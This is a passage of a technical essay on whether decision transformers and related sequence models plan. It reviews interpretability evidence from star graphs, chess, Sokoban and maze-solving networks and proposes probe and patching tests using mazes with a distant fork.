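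The problem of choosing a description is harder to answer, and it applies to MemoryDT. At a high requested return, the model's behaviour fits "go to the matching object", "earn the reward" and "do what the successful agent did", and Bloom's four versions of the task can't distinguish between them.

More varied layouts could separate some of these descriptions of the goal. Suppose the log comes from agents that always take the left-hand corridor to the matching object, even when the right-hand one is shorter. If the left-hand corridor is blocked and the model still reaches the object, it is doing more than repeating the agents' route. New layouts could not separate reaching the matching object from earning the reward, because the two are the same event in this task. Researchers can test two descriptions against each other only where they predict different actions, but in a grid world researchers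 can at least build layouts where this happens.

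## Are these models a clean setting for studying planning?

Planning means choosing an action by internally representing and comparing its later consequences. A network could represent a goal without planning how to reach it. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, split a similar definition into three conditions that researchers can check separately. The system must form plans (sequences of possible future actions), it must evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and they must influence what it does.

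Decision transformers are trained only to predict the next recorded action, which a network can often do without planning. So they may not plan, even though their small size and long action sequences make them look convenient for studying planning.

### What can pass for planning

A network could memorise a response to each state. In a maze, for example, it could follow the best route by storing which way to turn at each square, without representing where any turn leads. Memorisation would almost be enough for MemoryDT, since its task has only four versions. Testing on unfamiliar layouts reveals this kind of memorisation, because the network has stored no responses for them.

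A network may also represent the present state in detail. A planner needs to do this, but a network could do it without planning. Othello-GPT represents the board, for example, but this doesn't show whether it works out what the board would look like after a possible move and the opponent's reply.

Imitation of someone else's plan is harder to rule out. A network that copies a route-finding program's moves may avoid dead ends even if only the program compared routes. Offline RL sequence models learn entirely from recorded behaviour, so imitation could always explain their far-sighted behaviour.

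### Why copying a planner need not teach planning

Most moves in a recorded route are easy to predict. The correct turn at a junction may depend on something far away, but the next twenty moves just follow the corridor.

Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, built a task that isolates this problem. The input lists the connections of a star-shaped graph in random order. Several arms lead out from a central node, and the end of one arm is the goal. The network has to write out the path from the centre to the goal, and trains on the usual loss,

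$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{i} \log p_\theta(r_i \mid p, r_{<i}),$$

where $p$ is the description of the graph and $r_1, r_2, \ldots$ are the nodes of the correct path after the centre. Suppose there are five arms of four nodes each. To predict $r_1$, the network has to find out which arm ends at the goal. But when it predicts $r_2$, $r_3$ and $r_4$ during training, its input already includes the correct earlier nodes. It only has to look up which node comes after the last one.

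The networks learned little beyond this lookup. They trained on 200,000 graphs until they made no errors on them, but on new graphs with $d$ arms they chose the correct arm only about $1/d$ of the time, no better than guessing. This happened with a small transformer, the pretrained GPT-2 Large, and Mamba, a recurrent alternative to transformers. When a network was started on a random arm, it nearly always followed that arm to the end.

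The task has an easy solution, because only one path leads back from the goal to the centre, and networks did far better when they had to write the path in reverse. Bachmann and Nagarajan think the lookup uses up the training signal from the later nodes, so the network has to learn a whole chain of operations from the first node alone. If the chain has four steps with 10 candidate operations each, the network has to find one combination out of $10^4 = 10{,}000$, and a nearly correct combination scores no better than a bad one. When Bachmann and Nagarajan hid the earlier nodes during training, networks learned some of the easier graphs, but in most cases they could no longer fit even the training data.

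The same imbalance between easy and difficult moves affects a decision transformer trained on maze routes. The return-to-go doesn't correct this imbalance, because it indicates that a trip succeeded but not which corridor led to the goal.

The star graph is an extreme case, though, with one difficult choice per example. *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-star Task for Language Models* (2024) describes it as a proposed counterexample to the idea that next-token prediction is enough to learn any task. That is a much weaker claim than saying next-token prediction never teaches planning. In an ordinary maze, some forks are only a square or two from the goal. A network could learn those first and then more distant ones, although Bachmann and Nagarajan did not test this.

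### A test with a distant fork

Two nearly identical mazes can help distinguish planning from behavior that only looks like it. In both, an agent at a junction can go left or right, and the two corridors look alike for several squares. The left corridor later forks into a dead end and a branch that passes through a square X on its way to the goal. X is open in maze A, where the left route takes 12 steps, but is a wall in maze B. The right route takes 20 steps in both mazes, so the best first move is left in A and right in B.

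Researchers could run three tests while the agent is still at the junction:

| Test | If the network plans | If it does not |
|---|---|---|
| Probe for the agent's later moves, such as its turn at the fork | Predicts them in new mazes, and does so better than a probe trained on the raw maze | Does no better than the raw-maze probe, although another probe may still read whether X is open |
| Ablate the attention that carries information from X | The first move gets worse in mazes where X matters, but the agent still follows corridors | The first move stays the same, or all behaviour gets worse |
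| Patch the activation for X from maze B into maze A | The first move changes from left to right, and so does the route that the probe reads | The first move usually stays the same |

The comparison with the raw maze matters because a powerful probe could solve the maze on its own. An ablation that doesn't change the model's behavior is also weak evidence against planning, since another part of the network may carry the same information.

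A successful patch doesn't prove planning either. The network might have learned the rule "if X is a wall, go right". To rule this out, researchers can add a bypass around X and vary the length of the right route:

| Square X | Bypass | Left route | Right route | Best first move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open | Closed | 12 steps | 20 steps | Left |
| Wall | Closed | None | 20 steps | Right |
| Wall | Open | 14 steps | 20 steps | Left |
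| Wall | Open | 14 steps | 13 steps | Right |

The simple rule fails in the third maze. A network that only checks whether the left corridor reaches the goal gets the third maze right but fails in the fourth, where both routes reach the goal and the right choice depends on their lengths.

The patching test is awkward in most decision transformers because they pack the whole observation into one state token. In MemoryDT, for example, the later layers would have no separate activation for X. Changing X's vector before it enters the state token is equivalent to changing the maze, so it can show that X matters but not how the network uses X. A network with one token per square avoids this problem.

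### The Trajectory Transformer's search

*Offline Reinforcement Learning as One Big Sequence Modeling Problem* (2021) introduced the Trajectory Transformer, an offline RL sequence model that does compare the consequences of actions, but with help from a program outside the network. The network predicts states and rewards as well as actions. To choose an action, the program runs a beam search, which extends several candidate sequences one token at a time and keeps only the most promising.

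Suppose the program keeps two candidates. The network predicts a reward of 3 for going left, 1 for going right and 0 for waiting, so the program drops waiting. It then uses the network to predict the next reward, which is 0 after going left and 9 after going right. The totals are 3 and 10, so the agent goes right, and the program searches again from the new state. If the program had kept only one candidate, it would have dropped going right before predicting the reward of 9.

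The 2021 paper warns that maximising predicted reward in this way can be short-sighted. According to *A Survey on Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022), the search also uses the network's estimates of the return-to-go, which help account for rewards beyond the end of the search. *Deep Generative Models for Decision-Making and Control* (2023) reports that the method was competitive with the best earlier methods on offline benchmarks.

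The complete system plans, but the network may only be predicting what happens next. The same network imitates the recorded behaviour if the program ranks sequences by their probability instead of their reward. The presence of a search is therefore not evidence about whether the network itself plans. To test that, researchers would have to switch the search off and run the fork test on the actions the network predicts by itself.

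The decision transformer has no such search, so if it plans at all, it has to do so internally.

### Look-ahead in a chess network

The chess engine Leela Chess Zero also combines a network with a search program. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studies the network without the search. The network is a transformer with 15 layers and 109 million parameters, and it chooses a move from the current position in a single pass.

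The Leela network is especially relevant to offline RL sequence models because it learned to copy a planner, through supervised training on searches that an earlier version of Leela had carried out.

Jenner and colleagues started with 900,000 chess puzzles and kept the 22,500 that Leela solved but a weaker version of Leela did not. These puzzles should be hard to solve by simple rules. In one, White moves a knight to g6, a pawn takes it, and White's rook gives checkmate on h4. A network that looks ahead should represent the rook's move to h4 before choosing the knight move.

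Leela has a separate token for each square of the board, so the researchers could patch activations one square at a time. For each puzzle, they found a small change to the position that strongly affected Leela's choice of move but hardly affected the weaker network's. They then patched activations from the changed position into the original and measured how much the log odds of the correct move, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, fell.

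In layer 10, patching the destination of the third move (h4 in the example) reduced the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability from 50% to 13%. Excluding that square, the changed square and the first move's destination, the most influential square in each puzzle had an average effect of only 0.55. The changed square mattered most in early layers, the third move's destination in the middle, and the first move's destination near the end. We would expect this if the network computed a later move and then used it to choose the first.

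One attention head in layer 12 seems to carry information from the third move's destination square back to the first move's. Zeroing the attention weight between these two squares reduced the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles. Zeroing the head's other 4,095 weights had a much smaller effect.

Other heads attend along the legal moves of a particular piece, such as a knight. Jenner and colleagues stopped the heads for the piece making the third move from carrying information out of that move's destination. This was meant to hide what the piece could do once it got there, and it reduced the log odds by at least 1.5 in 60% of puzzles. A probe also predicted the third move's destination with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for probes on a randomly initialised copy of the network.

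This is strong evidence of look-ahead, though only for the kind of puzzle selected for the study. In 83% of the puzzles, the first two moves have the same destination, usually because a player sacrifices a piece. The effects were weaker in the others.

Jenner and colleagues followed one line of play and did not test whether Leela compares alternatives, so they did not establish planning in the full sense. In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) reports evidence that the network processes several possible move sequences and information about positions up to seven moves ahead, though this look-ahead depends heavily on the position.

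A network might also look ahead without that determining its final choice. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) repeats Jenner and colleagues' tests on what it calls forgotten puzzles, to find out whether look-ahead breaks down or works normally but doesn't affect the move. Its subtitle, "Learned Priors Override Look-Ahead", gives the second answer. A network's mistakes are therefore not good evidence that it can't look ahead.

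### Plans in Sokoban agents

Sokoban is a puzzle game in which a player pushes boxes onto targets. One bad push can make a level unsolvable, so planning ahead helps. Bush and colleagues studied an agent that plays on an 8-by-8 grid with four boxes. The agent is a three-layer recurrent convolutional network that runs three rounds of computation before each move. It trained online for 250 million steps, without an explicit model of the game.

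The researchers trained linear probes to predict, for each square, the direction from which the agent would next enter it and the direction in which a box would next leave it. The probes did far better on the agent's activations than on the raw board. Together, their predictions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets.

They then made the agent wait five steps before moving. The board stayed the same, but the predicted routes became more accurate as the agent kept computing. During training, the agent began to solve more levels when given such a wait at about the time these representations developed. Memorised responses would not obviously improve with waiting.

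To test whether the routes affected behaviour, they built levels with a short route and a long one. They added a probe's "never" direction to the activations for squares on the short route. At the start of the long route, they added the direction for the appropriate movement. They counted the intervention as a success if the agent solved the level by the long route.

| Intervention | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
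|---|---|---|---|
| Redirecting the agent | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| The same, with random probe directions | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Redirecting a box | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| The same, with random probe directions | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

The agent's own representations clearly influenced its route much more than the random directions did, although results for the random directions varied widely, with standard deviations of up to 38 percentage points.

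The evidence that the agent evaluates its plans is less direct. Bush and colleagues show examples in which the probes first decode a shorter but impossible route, then a longer one that works. They describe this evidence as qualitative.

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) describe a possible mechanism in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*. They partly reverse-engineered another recurrent convolutional network trained to play Sokoban by online reinforcement learning. The network stores future moves in particular channels, and its learned filters extend these moves into routes, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. Obstacles produce negative values, which spread back along a blocked route and erase its last few steps, so an alternative route can replace it.

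These agents satisfy the definition of planning better than the chess network does, but they learned by acting and receiving rewards, so a network trained to copy a Sokoban player might not develop the same mechanism. Planning doesn't seem to require recurrence, because Bush and colleagues also report evidence of it in a non-recurrent agent.

### Transformers trained on mazes

Transformers that learn to write out maze solutions are closer to decision transformers. *Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks* (Spies, Edwards and colleagues, 2024) examines two such networks, trained by next-token prediction. The input lists the connections between neighbouring squares in random order, followed by the start and the target, and the network continues with the shortest path. Each maze has only one solution and fits on a 7-by-7 grid. The networks have six layers and about 19 million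 parameters, and they solved 96.6% and 94.3% of mazes.

These scores show that next-token training doesn't always cause the failure that Bachmann and Nagarajan found. The networks must usually be taking the correct first step, even when the target is several forks away. The maze study doesn't explain the difference.

An earlier study, *Structured World Representations in Maze-Solving Transformers* (2023), had used linear probes to read the walls of a maze from a transformer's activations. Spies and colleagues tested whether the networks use this internal map. They found attention heads in the first layer that gather information about both ends of each connection into one token, and then trained sparse autoencoders on that layer's output. One network represented each connection with its own feature. The other also used a general feature shared by all connections, which may be why earlier attempts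 to edit the map with probes had failed.

Turning on the feature for a missing connection could make a network behave as though that connection existed. Adding connections this way worked better than removing them, and it worked 35% of the time in the network with the shared feature.

This is close to patching square X, and it provides causal evidence of a map, but it doesn't show how the network finds a route through the map. The reported success rates combine many connections, so they don't show how often a distant change altered the first step. Because each maze has only one solution, a network never has to compare two routes that both reach the target.

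### Routes stored in memory

A network may also work out part of a route in advance. Fang and Rajan (2025), in *From Memories to Maps*, trained a three-layer transformer to solve new navigation tasks from examples in its context. The context records an exploring agent's steps, each with a state, action, next state and reward. The last token gives the agent's current state, and the network predicts the best action there. Training was supervised, with optimal actions as the labels rather than the actions the explorer took.

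One set of tasks used a 5-by-5 grid with a hidden reward, and the other used branching mazes with up to seven levels. Each new task gave the states new random codes, so the network couldn't rely on memorised responses to particular states. In the grid, it performed almost as well as possible after the reward had appeared once in the recordings. In over 60% of test runs, compared with 2% for random actions, it also took shortcuts that the explorer had never taken.

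Fang and Rajan first checked for model-free learning, in which an agent stores a value for each state and moves towards higher values. A linear probe could read such values in the grid, but it worked better when the values reflected straight-line distance to the goal instead of the number of moves, so the network seemed to represent geometry. In the branching maze, the values were readable only within two or three steps of the reward, so they could not guide the agent from farther away.

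The researchers also rejected standard model-based planning as an explanation, because it would have to retrieve the states between the agent and the goal when choosing an action. The network instead relied mainly on memories from near the agent and near the goal. It still chose correctly when the researchers blocked attention from the current state to memories of the steps in between.

The memory tokens contain the results of earlier calculations. In the grid, they encode each state's position and its direction from the goal. The network seems to calculate the angle from the agent to the goal and choose an action that moves in that direction.

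The branching maze has 127 states, and the best action in all but a few of them is to move back towards the entrance. Only the six states on the path from the entrance to the reward require a left or right turn. The network marks memories that lie on this path. If the agent's current state appears in a marked memory, the network takes the turn from that memory. Otherwise, it moves back.

These results are stronger evidence against one kind of planning than against planning in general. The marks become readable first near the two ends of the path and later in the middle, as if the network were joining up a route in advance. This is more than a memorised response, but the tests don't show that the network compares alternative routes. The tests also show that a researcher who looked only at the final token could miss most of the calculation.

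### Which tasks would be informative

The tasks in Fang and Rajan's study allowed shortcuts that made a full plan unnecessary. In an open grid, the agent needs only a direction, and in a branching maze it has a good default action. A better task for an offline RL sequence model would include walls that often make the direct route wrong, and early choices whose effects appear many steps later. It should include thousands of layouts, with some held out for testing. Forks at many distances would give the network easier cases to learn from and let researchers measure how far ahead it looks.

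Hiding part of the environment's state can make earlier steps useful to a decision transformer. When the model sees the complete state at every step, its attention to earlier steps may serve no purpose, as on the D4RL walking tasks. Learning to look ahead doesn't require hidden state, since networks can do so in chess and Sokoban, where the whole board is visible.

Hidden state could also solve the problem of the single state token. Suppose the agent first walks past square X, sees whether it is open, and returns to the junction, where X is out of view. If the agent makes the same moves whether X is open or blocked, the information about X enters through the state tokens from those earlier steps. Researchers can patch those tokens without changing what the agent currently sees.

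The return token could spoil this test. If every step carries a penalty, a 12-step trip has a higher return than a 20-step trip, so the return-to-go may reveal which maze the agent is in. A network could then learn to turn left whenever the requested return is high. One solution is to give a reward of 1 for reaching the goal within a step limit that only the best route meets, and to request a return of 1 in both mazes. The mazes should also be deterministic, since requesting a high return can otherwise favour actions that succeeded by luck over a good plan.

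A brief search in late 2026 found no test of this kind on a return-conditioned model, but it could easily have missed one. It did find *Toward Explainable Offline RL* (2025), which the searches described earlier had missed. That paper examines the internal representations of a decision transformer variant, so such work did not stop completely after 2024. It compares models trained with and without intrinsic motivation, an extra training signal that doesn't come from the task's own rewards. Its statistics measure how this signal changes the representations, not whether the model plans.

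The sequence models that Kobayashi and colleagues trained come closest to a clean setting for studying planning. Researchers can read subgoals inside these models and use them to control behaviour, which the paper presents as evidence that next-token predictors can form plans. But a model can represent its next subgoal without comparing ways to reach it. The models also received no information about which new order of subgoals would earn a reward, and sampling their actions produced a successful sequence only about once in a million attempts. This low success rate isn't evidence against planning, because a network can't plan for a task it hasn't been given.

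Sokoban may be the easiest place to start, since researchers already have agents that seem to plan and probes that can read their routes. They could record one of these agents, train a decision transformer on its games and apply the same probes and interventions. If the transformer represented routes that controlled its moves in new levels, it would have learned at least part of planning by copying a planner. If it solved those levels equally well without such routes, researchers would have to look for the method it used instead, perhaps one like the stored calculations that Fang and Rajan found.
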